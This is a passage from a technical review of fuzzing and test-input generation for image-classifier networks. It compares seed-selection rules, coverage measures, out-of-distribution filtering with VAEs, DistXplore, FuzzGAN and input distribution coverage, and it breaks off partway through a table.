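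On LeNet-1, this rule reached 86.1% k-multisection coverage, against 79.9% for random sampling and 74.9% for sampling from clusters of similar pictures. But on a CIFAR-10 network it reached 37.5% strong neuron activation coverage, while both alternatives exceeded 40%. These comparisons measure only coverage, so they don't show whether spreading the selections led to different failures.

### How many seeds lead to a failure

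Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, measured how much of the seed set each seed-selection rule uses. They compared TensorFuzz's rule, DeepHunter's rule and their own, Equalized Sampling, which skips an initial seed once the fuzzer has mutated it more than 100 times. They tested every combination of the three rules, seven coverage measures and four datasets, and ran each of the 84 set-ups for up to 15,000 iterations. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes).

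Most earlier experiments started from a random sample of a few hundred or a thousand test images, but Vekariya and colleagues used every test image that the network classified correctly. Their mutations included fog, rain, motion blur, and changes in brightness and contrast, with no limit on the distance from the seed. They calculated the share of initial seeds from which the fuzzer derived at least one failure.

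| Dataset | Initial seeds | DeepHunter's rule | Equalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,860 | 63.6% | about 79% |
| SVHN | 24,166 | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| GTSRB | 12,593 | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | about 82% | 99.4% |
| Mean | | 64.61% | 77.58% |

The two approximate values follow from the reported means. With TensorFuzz's rule, an average of only 6.99% of seeds produced failures, ranging from about 4% on SVHN to 10.3% on CIFAR-100. At the SVHN rate, a developer who collected and labelled 24,166 images of house numbers would get failures from fewer than a thousand of them.

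Equalized Sampling has almost no advantage over DeepHunter's rule on SVHN, and Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN images fail to raise coverage whichever rule selects them. A simpler reason may be that their algorithm also runs out of iterations, since it picks one seed per iteration and 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds. The cap of 100 probably matters less than it seems. Changing it to anything between 50 and 250 moved the result by only about one percentage point, and on MNIST an even spread would give each seed just one or two picks, so most of Equalized Sampling's benefit may come from taking the next seed in the queue.

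The coverage measure had little effect on the share of seeds used but a very large effect on the running time. The fastest was latent space class dispersion (LSCD), where "latent space" refers to the classifier's own final-layer outputs and not to a generative model. For each class i, LSCD takes the mean output vector c_i of the training pictures and averages the distance of the n_i test pictures from it:

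LSCD_i = (1/n_i) · Σ_j ‖s_ij − c_i‖

Here s_ij is the output vector of the j-th test picture in the class. The fuzzer keeps a mutant if it lies further from its class's mean than its parent did. This needs one distance calculation per mutant, whereas k-multisection coverage with k = 1,500 requires checking 1,500 sections for every neuron.

| Measure guiding the fuzzer | Mean time per run |
|---|---|
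| LSCD | 128 minutes |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 148 minutes |
| Mahalanobis-distance surprise coverage | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | about 18.6 hours |
| K-multisection coverage | 52.5 hours |

The two surprise measures also use the final-layer outputs. One estimates how improbable a picture's output vector is under the training data, and the other measures the vector's distance from the class mean, scaled by how much the training vectors vary in each direction. On CIFAR-100, the run with k-multisection coverage took six and a half days on a single consumer graphics card and reached 75.8% on that measure. The LSCD run reached 79.8% on the same measure in 126 minutes.

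### What the retraining gain measures

Vekariya and colleagues also retrained each network on the failures found with one coverage measure and tested it on failures found with the others. Mean accuracy on these held-out images rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. Mean accuracy on the original test set fell by 0.37 points. The largest drop was on GTSRB, at 3.1 points in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 2.35.

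The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the held-out pictures are failures of the original network, so its accuracy on them had to be near zero. They also come from the same transformations and largely the same seeds as the retraining data. On CIFAR-100, where 99.4% of the seeds led to a failure, a network retrained on a foggy picture of a bicycle may well have been tested on a rainy picture of the same bicycle. The result shows that a network can learn to handle this fuzzer's fog and rain, but not that it handles changes the fuzzer never makes any better than before.

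The small loss on the original test set has a similar weakness. Vekariya and colleagues call that set independent because they didn't retrain on it, but they used its pictures as the seeds. The retrained networks had therefore seen altered copies of many test pictures, with the correct labels. This may help explain why accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test set rose by more than three points.

The comparison between selection rules is more informative. Networks retrained on failures from TensorFuzz's rule lost an average of 21.05 points on the original test set, and 42.77 points on CIFAR-100. On the held-out CIFAR-100 failures, Equalized Sampling gained 60.10 points more than TensorFuzz's rule and 6.65 more than DeepHunter's, although DeepHunter's did slightly better on SVHN. Repeatedly mutating the same few seeds evidently produces poor training data. Some of Equalized Sampling's advantage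 could still come from the overlap, since a rule that uses more test pictures as seeds also puts more of them into the retraining data.

This does not establish that a fuzzer that uses more seeds finds more kinds of failure. If the network fails on 7,000 photographs because of thick fog, all 7,000 seeds count as used, but the developer has learned of only one weakness. Vekariya and colleagues leave sorting the failures into kinds to future work. Even a fuzzer that used all its seeds would produce no crossed seven if none of those seeds had a bar.

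### Finding more from the same seeds

Defenders of mutation can argue that fuzzers are far from exhausting the regions around their existing seeds. If better guidance finds many new failures from the same few hundred pictures, the seeds are not yet what limits the fuzzer. NSGen's lead over other criteria from the same 1,000 photographs supports this, but SUNTest is a better test because its developers counted kinds of failure as well as failures.

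*White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models through Suspicious Neuron Awareness* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents SUNTest and defines a fault type as a pair of true and predicted labels. If the network classifies a 3 as a 5, the fault type is 3 → 5, and a second 3 classified as a 5 does not increase the number of types found. Ten classes allow 10 × 9 = 90 types, and a hundred classes allow 9,900.

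SUNTest first looks for "suspicious" neurons, which tend to be active when the network is wrong. It runs the training pictures through the network and counts how often each neuron in one late layer is active on pictures the network classifies correctly and on those it gets wrong. Each neuron has its own activation threshold, based on its most common outputs. SUNTest then scores the neurons with formulas that programmers use to locate faulty lines of code. One formula, Ochiai, divides the number of errors on which the neuron was active by √(all errors × all pictures on which it was active). A neuron active on 80 of 100 errors and on 320 correctly classified pictures scores 80/√(100 × 400) = 0.4. SUNTest treats the 10% of neurons with the highest scores as suspicious.

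The fuzzer then mutates each of 200 seeds for five rounds. A mutant replaces its parent if the network still classifies the mutant correctly and the mutant has a higher fitness F(x) = f(x) + g(x). Here f(x) is the sum of the outputs of a random 80% of the suspicious neurons, and g(x) is the distance from the nearest earlier failure, which should favour unusual pictures. But the printed formula for g compares only the totals of the neurons' outputs, so it can treat two pictures that activate quite different neurons as identical.

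SUNTest also learns which of its ten operators to use. Four of them add noise or change random pixels, and the others shift, rotate, brighten or blur the picture. The reward for an operator is

reward = (new fault types found / times used) × (times it raised fitness / times used)

If SUNTest has used an operator 50 times, with 5 new fault types and 20 rises in fitness, the operator's reward is 5/50 × 20/50 = 0.04. SUNTest ranks the operators by reward. It always accepts a move to a higher-ranked operator, and it accepts a move k places down with probability 0.9^k, so weaker operators still get some use.

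Guo and colleagues compared SUNTest with three fuzzers that change pixels along the gradient: DLFuzz, ADAPT (which learns during the run which neurons to target) and RobOT (which follows measures of robustness instead of coverage). All of them started from 200 seeds, chosen in six ways. The table gives the mean number of fault types across the six ways of choosing seeds.

| Network | DLFuzz | ADAPT | RobOT | SUNTest |
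|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 54.4 | 29.8 | 28.5 | 72.9 |
| MNIST, ConvNet | 54.3 | 15.5 | 33.8 | 81.4 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 59.9 | 61.3 | 53.4 | 76.7 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 73.4 | 56.6 | 52.4 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 71.4 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 59.0 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 341.6 | 266.7 | 188.2 | 464.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 377.3 | 300.8 | 210.2 | 412.4 |

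On average, SUNTest found 29.2 more fault types than DLFuzz, 60.4 more than ADAPT and 80.9 more than RobOT. The two CIFAR-100 networks, which have 9,900 possible types, account for much of these differences. On the six ten-class networks, SUNTest found about 13 more types than DLFuzz on average. It also found an average of 100 to 310 more failures in total.

These results partly support the reply. On LeNet-5, the method of choosing the 200 seeds hardly affected SUNTest, which found between 68 and 75 fault types. Replacing RobOT with SUNTest made a far larger difference. But ADAPT found between 12 and 54 types on the same network, depending on the seeds, so seed choice can matter a lot for a fuzzer with weaker guidance or fewer operators.

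The results also confirm that more failures don't always mean more types of failure. When RobOT started from the CIFAR-100 pictures that ResNet18 was least certain about, 996 of a possible 1,000 mutants were failures, but they covered only 158 types. With randomly chosen seeds, it found 883 failures covering 240 types.

It is harder to say how much of SUNTest's lead comes from guidance. Its rivals only adjust pixels along the gradient, while SUNTest can also rotate, shift and blur, so it searches a larger region around each seed. Guo and colleagues write that the operators define the search space. They also tested a version that chose among the same operators at random, and it found significantly fewer failures and fault types. Guidance therefore contributes something, although the reward for each operator depends on the same fault types that the evaluation counts. Coverage seems to be a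 weaker guide, because changing the coverage measure made little difference to the retraining gain in Vekariya and colleagues' experiments.

SUNTest's retraining test was stricter than the one in *FuzzInsight*. Guo and colleagues evaluated the retrained networks on test images not used as seeds, mixed with adversarial examples from four standard attacks that are not among SUNTest's operators. Accuracy rose by an average of 13.06 points. This figure isn't directly comparable with 77.53 because the networks and data differ, but it is probably closer to what retraining achieves on inputs that a fuzzer's own transformations did not produce.

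The number of fault types is a rough measure of diversity. Some types may be false, because a rotation or shift can change the true class and nobody checked the labels by eye. One weakness can also produce many types. If the network classifies every heavily blurred digit as an 8, that adds nine types. Different weaknesses can also share a type. If the network misclassifies a tilted seven and a crossed seven as 4s for different reasons, both errors count as the single type 7 → 4.

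## Do mutated inputs drift away from the training distribution?

Many mutated inputs fall outside the training distribution, according to statistical models of the training data, but the share varies widely. Dola and colleagues tested three mutation-based tools on eight networks in 2021 and found that, on average, 42% of the test inputs were out-of-distribution. The share ranged from under 1% to 100% across individual tools and networks, and it changed a lot when they used a different statistical model.

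### Scoring a test input with a VAE

Dola and colleagues trained a VAE on the same pictures as the classifier and used it to score each test input x. The VAE's decoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the pixel values. The score, called the reconstruction probability, is the density of x under the resulting distribution, p(x | μ, σ).

If each pixel has its own normal distribution, the score is the product of one factor per pixel. Suppose the decoder gives a background pixel a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but the pixel's real value is 0.5. That value is four standard deviations from the mean, so the pixel's factor is about 3,000 times smaller than its maximum. A faint pattern of grey squares behind a handwritten 3 shrinks the factors of many pixels in this way, so the picture gets a tiny score even though the digit is still easy to read.

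To turn the score into a yes-or-no decision, Dola and colleagues needed a threshold. They took a second dataset to represent foreign inputs, with pictures of the same size but no classes in common. For MNIST this was FashionMNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, and for SVHN it was CIFAR-10. They scored both test sets, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

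F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of rejected pictures that are foreign, and recall is the share of foreign pictures that the threshold rejects. For MNIST, the best threshold reached an F-measure of 0.99, wrongly rejecting 0.3% of the digits and accepting 1.42% of the clothing pictures. For SVHN, the best threshold reached an F-measure of 0.94, wrongly rejecting 2.4% of the house numbers and accepting 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

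### How many tests fell outside

The three tools were DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic reasoning about which input would activate another neuron. Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore and DLFuzz from 500 seeds per dataset. They ran DeepConcolic from one seed for 12 hours, as its developers had done. The table shows the share of tests that the VAE rejected.

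| Tool | Four MNIST networks | Four SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, light | 94% and 63% on two, under 1% on the others | lowest of the three constraints on average |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | over 90% | higher than light on average |
| DeepXplore, blackout | under 1% | higher than light on average |
| DLFuzz | 36–46% on three, under 1% on the fourth | 9–20% |
| DeepConcolic | 100% | 100% |

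Some of this spread probably comes from the images. MNIST digits have a black background, so most of the dark patches the blackout constraint adds change nothing, whereas the same patches are visible on a photograph of a house number. DLFuzz's pixel changes may stand out less in photographs, which already vary in lighting and noise, than on the clean background of a digit.

The results differ so much that their average depends on which tools and constraints are included, so 42% is not a general rate for mutation. The figure also doesn't cover fuzzers that rotate, scale or blur images, such as DeepHunter, because none of the three tools does this.

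### A different model gives a different answer

Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates the density of a picture directly. With its threshold set in the same way, it separated digits from clothing even better than the VAE did, wrongly rejecting 0.14% of the digits and accepting 0.56% of the clothing. Both models rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests as out-of-distribution, but PixelCNN++ rejected fewer of DeepXplore's tests than the VAE did.

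PixelCNN++ rejected more than 60% of DLFuzz's SVHN tests, while the VAE rejected 9–20%. PixelCNN++ also rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests. Dola and colleagues write that the two sets of results follow the same trend, although they also conclude that the number of rejected tests is sensitive to the generative model. There is no common trend on the fourth MNIST network, where the VAE accepted more than 99% of the DLFuzz tests and PixelCNN++ accepted none.

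Both models had done almost perfectly on the data used to set their thresholds, so that check is evidently a poor test of how they handle mutated digits. One reason is that clothing is too easy to tell from digits. Suppose real digits have log scores between −120 and −80, pictures of clothing score between −500 and −300, and a mutated digit scores −200. Any threshold between −300 and −120 separates digits from clothing perfectly, giving an F-measure of 1, but a threshold of −250 accepts the mutated digit and a threshold of −150 rejects it. If the clothing were replaced with handwritten letters scoring between −180 and −130, the best threshold would be between −130 and −120, and the mutated digit would always be rejected.

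Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, criticise the common practice of using a different dataset as the foreign data. They argue that the differences that matter in practice are those of meaning within a specific context, such as object recognition. By that standard, a noisy image of a 7 wouldn't count as foreign, because it still shows a 7.

Sometimes no threshold works. For example, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. For this reason, Dola and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 as the tested dataset, so their results come only from pictures of digits.

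### Coverage from out-of-distribution tests

Out-of-distribution tests can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. Dola and colleagues took the first 100 in-distribution tests and the first 100 out-of-distribution tests that DeepXplore produced for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The in-distribution tests activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 36/52 = 0.692. The out-of-distribution tests activated 35, including six that the in-distribution tests had not. Adding them raised coverage to 42/52 = 0.808.

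A developer comparing the two test sets by coverage would prefer the larger one, although the whole increase in coverage came from pictures unlike the training data. In an ordinary program, malformed input mostly runs the code that checks inputs and reports errors, so a developer can see from the coverage report which part of the program the tests reached. In a network, the same neurons process clean and distorted digits, and activating six more neurons with distorted digits does not test the network's accuracy on clean ones any more thoroughly.

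DLFuzz's tests for the same network show that coverage can also fail to reveal drift. The first 100 in-distribution tests activated 24 neurons, and the first 100 out-of-distribution tests activated 23 of the same neurons. A developer could not tell from these counts, or from the combined total of 24, that half of the 200 tests were out-of-distribution.

Guo and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, describe the assumption that higher coverage exposes more errors. That could still hold here, but the additional errors may be on pictures for which the network was never expected to be accurate. The problem can also grow during a run of a fuzzer such as DeepHunter, because the fuzzer adds distorted pictures that activate unusual neurons to its queue and then distorts them further.

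Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests across all eight networks, three tools and four coverage measures. The out-of-distribution tests reached at least as much coverage in 72% of the comparisons, but DeepConcolic inflates this figure. It accounts for a third of the comparisons and produced no in-distribution tests, so its out-of-distribution tests had at least as much coverage by default. Among the other 64 comparisons, the out-of-distribution tests reached at least as much coverage in 38, or 59%. These included 27 of the 32 comparisons for DeepXplore but only 11 of the 32 for DLFuzz, and five of those 11 were ties at zero. The groups also differ in size, and a larger group has more chances to raise coverage. The LeNet-1 example is more convincing because it compares 100 tests with 100.

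### Keeping mutants near the training data

A fuzzer can simply discard mutants with a low density, but it then wastes the time it spent making them. Dola and colleagues instead added the density to the objective that the fuzzer maximises:

obj(x) = obj₁(x) + λ · p(x | μ, σ)

Here obj₁ is DeepXplore's own objective, which rewards disagreement between networks and the activation of new neurons, and λ sets the weight of the density. At each step, the program scores the current picture with the VAE and uses the gradient of the whole sum to change the pixels. It saves the picture if the networks disagree and the density is above the threshold.

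Suppose the density is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.5. A heavily distorted 7 with obj₁ = 1.55 and a density of 0.1 has a total of 1.55 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.60. A cleaner 7 with obj₁ = 1.40 and a density of 0.6 has a total of 1.40 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.70. The cleaner 7 therefore ranks higher, although the distorted one would rank higher under DeepXplore alone.

Dola and colleagues ran both versions from 200 seeds per dataset, with up to 30 steps per seed, and counted the in-distribution failures.

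| Network | DeepXplore | DeepXplore with the VAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 1 | 29 |
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 3 | 54 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 3 | 56 |
| MNIST, custom network | 29 | 52 |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-A | 12 | 17 |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-B | 9 | 20 |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-C | 11 | 21 |
| SVHN, VGG19 | 53 | 83 |

The new version also matched or exceeded DeepXplore's neuron coverage on all eight networks when only in-distribution tests were counted. The reported average time per in-distribution test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. With the constraint, however, at most 83 of the 200 seeds produced tests, and on ALL-CNN-A 183 seeds produced none.

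The program discards any picture that the VAE scores below the threshold, so all of the saved tests are in-distribution by definition. The same VAE also determined which of DeepXplore's tests counted. PixelCNN++ might well reject some of the pictures in the right-hand column, since it classified DLFuzz's tests so differently from the VAE.

DRFuzz, a fuzzer from 2023, looks for regression faults, which are mistakes that appear when a developer updates a network. It uses a GAN to keep its mutants close to real pictures. A GAN's discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real, so a fuzzer can discard mutants with low estimates. But these estimates may be unreliable for pictures that a fuzzer has rotated or blurred, because a discriminator learns only to tell real pictures from those of its own generator.

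### Using distribution distance to move tests away

Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *DistXplore* (2023), also measure distributions, but they use the measurement to find failures further from the training data. Their fuzzer alters a whole set of pictures from one class until the network responds to them as it does to pictures from another class. It measures the difference between two sets, X with m members and Y with n, by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

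MMD(X, Y) = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The function k is large for similar members and small for different ones. The first and last terms measure similarity within each set, and the middle term measures similarity between the sets. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the MMD is 0 for {0, 1} and {0, 1}, about 0.43 for {0, 1} and {1, 2}, and about 1.61 for {0, 1} and {5, 6}.

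DistXplore applies this formula to the network's final-layer outputs before they become probabilities. It might start with 100 pictures of threes and 100 training pictures of eights. It makes 100 differently mutated copies of the set of threes and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects good copies, exchanges pictures between them and mutates some of the results. The algorithm tries to minimise |MMD − v|, where v is a chosen distance. With v = 0, the network's outputs for the altered threes should become statistically indistinguishable from its outputs for real eights. Wang and colleagues ran this for every pair of classes, which took 90 runs per network, each with up to 30 rounds.

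The mutations are image transformations like DeepHunter's, but with stricter limits on the size of the change. Wang and colleagues checked 10,000 failures per network by eye and judged 95.3% (SVHN) to 98.7% (CIFAR-10) of them valid. By this count, the fuzzer can move a set of images well away from the training data of its class while keeping nearly all of them recognisable.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether existing defences would detect the failures. One defence, Attack as Defense, measures how easily an attack can change the network's answer, because adversarial examples tend to be less stable than normal pictures. On an SVHN network, it detected 36% of DistXplore's failures, 62% of those from DeepHunter with k-multisection coverage, and 97% of those from a VAE-based tool that generates in-distribution tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-distribution errors are easier to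 detect. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the tools also change pictures differently. The VAE-based tool makes small, noise-like changes, while DistXplore can rotate and shift a picture. DeepHunter uses the same transformations as DistXplore, so the gap between 36% and 62% is better evidence that the guidance affects how easily failures are detected.

### Should a test input be in-distribution?

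Researchers who want in-distribution tests mainly care about what a developer can learn from a failure. A failure on a picture very unlike the training data doesn't show that training fell short, and someone still has to inspect the picture and decide whether it matters. Dola and colleagues warn that developers who must sort through many such pictures may stop using the tools. Wei Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, argue that testers who ignore the distribution are likely to waste their budget on examples that are irrelevant or that people would easily notice as unnatural. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, blame out-of-distribution inputs for unreliable testing.

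Wang and colleagues reply that the training set is only a sample of the inputs a network will receive. A traffic-sign classifier trained on clear photographs would still label the out-of-distribution pictures produced by fog, a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack. Vekariya and colleagues included fog and rain in their fuzzer, and a test that excluded such pictures would not measure how the network handles bad weather. Wang and colleagues also show altered images of digits, clothes and house numbers that are still easy to recognise but that Dola and colleagues' method rejects.

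Their retraining experiment gives some support to this position. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network on failures from different tools and tested it on failures the tools generated from new seeds. The table compares DistXplore with Wei Huang and colleagues' distribution-aware method.

| Source of the test failures | Accuracy after retraining with DistXplore | Accuracy after retraining with Huang's method |
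|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 59% | 4% |
| DeepHunter | 38% | 6% |
| Adversarial attacks | 75% | 60% |
| Distribution-aware tools | 83% | 51% |

Retraining on Huang's in-distribution failures hardly helped with rotated or shifted pictures. But Huang's method adds noise rather than rotating or shifting pictures, so the retraining data included no such changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the transformations strongly affect these results. The experiment shows that a network needs examples of the changes it will face, but not that out-of-distribution tests are better.

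Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, had earlier recommended taking the distribution into account without discarding everything outside it. They sorted errors into in-distribution and out-of-distribution and studied how useful each kind was for retraining. Distribution-aware retraining outperformed retraining that ignored the distribution by up to 21.5%. *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* likewise aims for unseen tests that are still relevant to the network's task, on the grounds that it is otherwise hard to judge whether an error is meaningful.

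Much of the disagreement is about what happens to an unfamiliar picture after deployment. Dola and colleagues suggest placing an out-of-distribution detector in front of the network, so that the system returns an error for unfamiliar inputs instead of a label. The developer would then test the network only on in-distribution pictures and test the detector on a wider range. In such a system, the network doesn't need to label a foggy photograph that the detector rejects. Without a detector, the network has to label it, and tests that leave out foggy photographs will miss any failures they cause.

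The suggestion works only if the detector stops the pictures the network would get wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports experiments in which very good out-of-distribution detection gave a false impression of safety. Comparing detectors on that task also failed to identify the one best at catching the network's errors. The two tasks differ because a network can misclassify an ordinary digit and correctly classify a strange one.

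The testing framework *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) does not automatically discard severe combinations of image changes, because bad weather and sensor faults often occur together. It leaves that decision to the developer. The framework applies up to four changes to each picture, such as blur, contrast and scaling, each at a severity from 0 to 5, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. To save time, it runs only the combinations with one or two changes and trains a second model to predict the network's accuracy on the rest.

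Arif and colleagues use the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as a stand-in for validity, to help the developer judge which combinations are plausible. KID is a form of MMD that compares altered and unaltered pictures by their features in a network trained on photographs. A low value means the two sets look alike. In one example, two combinations have the same total severity of 10, but the one with four changes has a KID of 0.043 and probably produces valid pictures, while the one with three has a KID of 0.088 and probably doesn't. After looking at examples, they suggest a limit of about 0.06 for that dataset. A developer can then ask for the network's robustness only on combinations below the limit.

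The framework can also predict KID for combinations of changes that it has not run. On two of the five benchmarks, these predictions were off by about 0.1 on average, so applying a limit as small as 0.06 there would require measured values. On another dataset, Arif and colleagues found that some pictures were easy to identify while others with the same KID score were unrecognizable. Some pictures with a higher KID were even easier to identify than pictures with a lower one. This is partly because KID compares whole sets of images, so each combination of changes gets a single score, even if the same blur ruins one photograph and barely affects another.

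## How can a fuzzer generate test inputs without a seed?

A fuzzer can generate test inputs without a seed by training a generative model on example images and decoding random latent vectors into new ones. But it needs another source of labels, and most randomly generated images are ordinary ones that the network classifies correctly.

FuzzGAN extends the auxiliary-classifier GAN, an earlier design that can produce a picture of a requested class.

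### Requesting a class

A developer cannot choose which digit a plain GAN trained on digits produces. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a first remedy, the conditional GAN, which gives both the generator and the discriminator the class label as an extra input. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) gave the label only to the generator, so their discriminator has to infer it from the picture.

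The generator turns a class c and a random vector z into a picture G(c, z). For any picture X, the discriminator returns the probability P(S | X) that its source S is real or fake, and a probability P(C | X) for each class. The source loss and the class loss measure how well it does both jobs:

L_S = E[log P(S = real | X_real)] + E[log P(S = fake | X_fake)]

L_C = E[log P(C = c | X_real)] + E[log P(C = c | X_fake)]

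L_S and L_C are called losses, but higher values are better because both are log-likelihoods of the correct answer. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise L_S + L_C and the generator to maximise L_C − L_S. The generator therefore scores well when the discriminator assigns the picture to the requested class and classifies it as real.

Suppose the developer requests a 7, and the discriminator assigns the resulting picture a 0.7 probability of being fake and a 0.6 probability of being a 7. The generator can influence only the terms for fake pictures, so its score for this one is log 0.6 − log 0.7 ≈ −0.15. If further training lowers the first probability to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.9, the score rises to log 0.9 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.59.

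Odena and colleagues found that image quality fell when they trained a GAN on more classes. They covered the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with 100 separate GANs, each trained on ten classes.

### What FuzzGAN adds

According to the abstract of *FuzzGAN*, its developers integrated the purpose of testing and the guidance of neuron coverage into these objectives. The abstract doesn't give the formulas. By analogy with DeepXplore, a simple version for the generator would be to maximise

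L_C − L_S + λ₁ · (1 − F(x)[c]) + λ₂ · f_n(x), where x = G(c, z)

Here F(x)[c] is the probability that the network under test assigns to the requested class, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. This is a sketch, and FuzzGAN's actual terms may differ.

DeepXplore uses the gradient of its objective to change the pixels of one picture. Training a generator with an objective like the one above follows the gradient further back and changes the generator's weights, which makes failures more likely for every random vector z. The training takes time, but each new test then needs only one pass through the generator. However, the generator learns the weaknesses of one network, so a developer who updates that network may have to train the generator again.

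The added testing term also does not make the test inputs more varied. If the network misclassifies one style of slanted 7, the generator can keep a high score by producing that style repeatedly. Neuron coverage may counteract this, but only while it rewards activating neurons that earlier tests have not activated.

The FuzzGAN paper reports that retraining the tested network on the generated tests improved it. The abstract doesn't name the two networks or their datasets, and it gives no figures for coverage or for the improvement from retraining. Its claim that the tests are diverse needs support from elsewhere, because sampling from a learned distribution doesn't guarantee diversity.

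### Why random samples miss unusual cases

Even a generator that reproduced its training distribution exactly would mostly produce images that the network classifies correctly. One LeNet-4 network in the experiments described below classifies 99.05% of the MNIST test set correctly, so it would misclassify about one in 105 digits from such a generator, the same rate as for newly collected handwritten digits.

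Combinations of unusual features are even rarer. Suppose 1 in 50 sevens has a bar through the stem, 1 in 50 leans heavily, and the two features are independent. Then 1 in 2,500 sevens has both, or about 1 in 25,000 digits. A fuzzer that samples 10,000 digits has a 67% chance of never producing a heavily leaning seven with a bar.

In practice, a GAN may drop part of the data through mode collapse. Odena and colleagues checked for this by comparing 100 random pairs of generated pictures in each ImageNet class. They used multi-scale structural similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for pictures that look more alike. Its mean was 0.05 for real photographs and 0.18 for generated ones. They report that 84.7% of the classes have diversity comparable to real data, but they counted any class that scored below 0.25, the score of the least varied class of real photographs. The generated pictures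 in the other 153 classes were no more varied than that class.

The generator also inherits the gaps in its training set. If none of the sevens in the training set has a bar, the generator is unlikely to draw one. The classifier is usually trained on the same pictures, so the generator is least likely to produce a barred seven when the classifier is least prepared for it. However, a generative model can combine features that appeared separately in its training set. After training on upright sevens with bars and leaning sevens without them, it may produce a leaning seven with a bar.

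Learn&Fuzz describes a related conflict in software fuzzing. Its model learns the structure of well-formed PDF files, but a fuzzer needs to break that structure to reach unexpected code. Learn&Fuzz uses the learned probabilities to decide where to break it. There is a similar trade-off in fuzzing image classifiers, since typical pictures cause few failures and very untypical ones may not show anything recognisable.

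### Dividing the latent space into bins

One way to find unusual cases without waiting for them to turn up is to divide the latent space into regions and check which ones the tests reach. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, developed a measure of this kind, known as IDC. It uses a VAE, partly because modern VAEs suffer less from mode collapse than GANs do. IDC processes a test set as follows:

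1. Discard pictures that an out-of-distribution detector rejects, because the VAE's encoder returns a latent vector for any picture, even static.
2. Encode each remaining picture and take the mean in each latent dimension as its coordinates.
3. Ignore "noise" dimensions, in which the encoder returns almost the same mean for every picture.
4. Discard vectors at an unusual distance from the origin, with the limits set by the user.
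5. Replace each coordinate with the number of the bin it falls into.
6. Count the different combinations of t bins, and divide by the number of combinations that are possible within the distance limits.

The detector in step 1 uses a score called likelihood regret. It trains the encoder a little further on a single picture and measures how much that picture's likelihood improves. The encoder already fits pictures like those it was trained on, so a large improvement suggests that the picture is out of distribution.

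The bins in step 5 have equal probability. If a latent dimension follows a standard normal distribution, four bins have boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and each holds a quarter of the vectors. The bins may not match features people would name, such as slant or stroke width, because one visible feature may affect several latent dimensions.

For example, Dola and colleagues measured the coverage of four test pictures based on dSprites, a collection of simple black-and-white shapes. The detector rejected one picture, which was entirely black. The VAE had five useful dimensions with four bins each, so there were 20 bins to cover. The other three pictures covered 11 of them, or 55%. Two more pictures, decoded from vectors chosen to fill the nine remaining bins, raised coverage to 100%.

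Covering each bin once doesn't test how features interact. A test set could contain leaning digits and thin digits but no digit that is both. Covering every combination of all dimensions is usually impossible, since ten dimensions with five bins each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. IDC therefore counts combinations of only t dimensions at a time, usually two or three. With k dimensions and p bins in each, there are C(k, t) · pᵗ such combinations before IDC removes the impossible ones. Here C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k dimensions.

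### Sixteen pictures for 48 pairs

Suppose a VAE has three latent dimensions with four bins each. There are three ways to choose two dimensions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of bins, which makes 48 pairs. Each picture has one bin in each dimension, so it covers three pairs. Covering all 48 pairs therefore takes at least 48 / 3 = 16 pictures, and the arrangement below shows that 16 are enough. Each cell stands for one picture and gives its bin in the third dimension.

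| | Second dimension: bin 1 | bin 2 | bin 3 | bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension: bin 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
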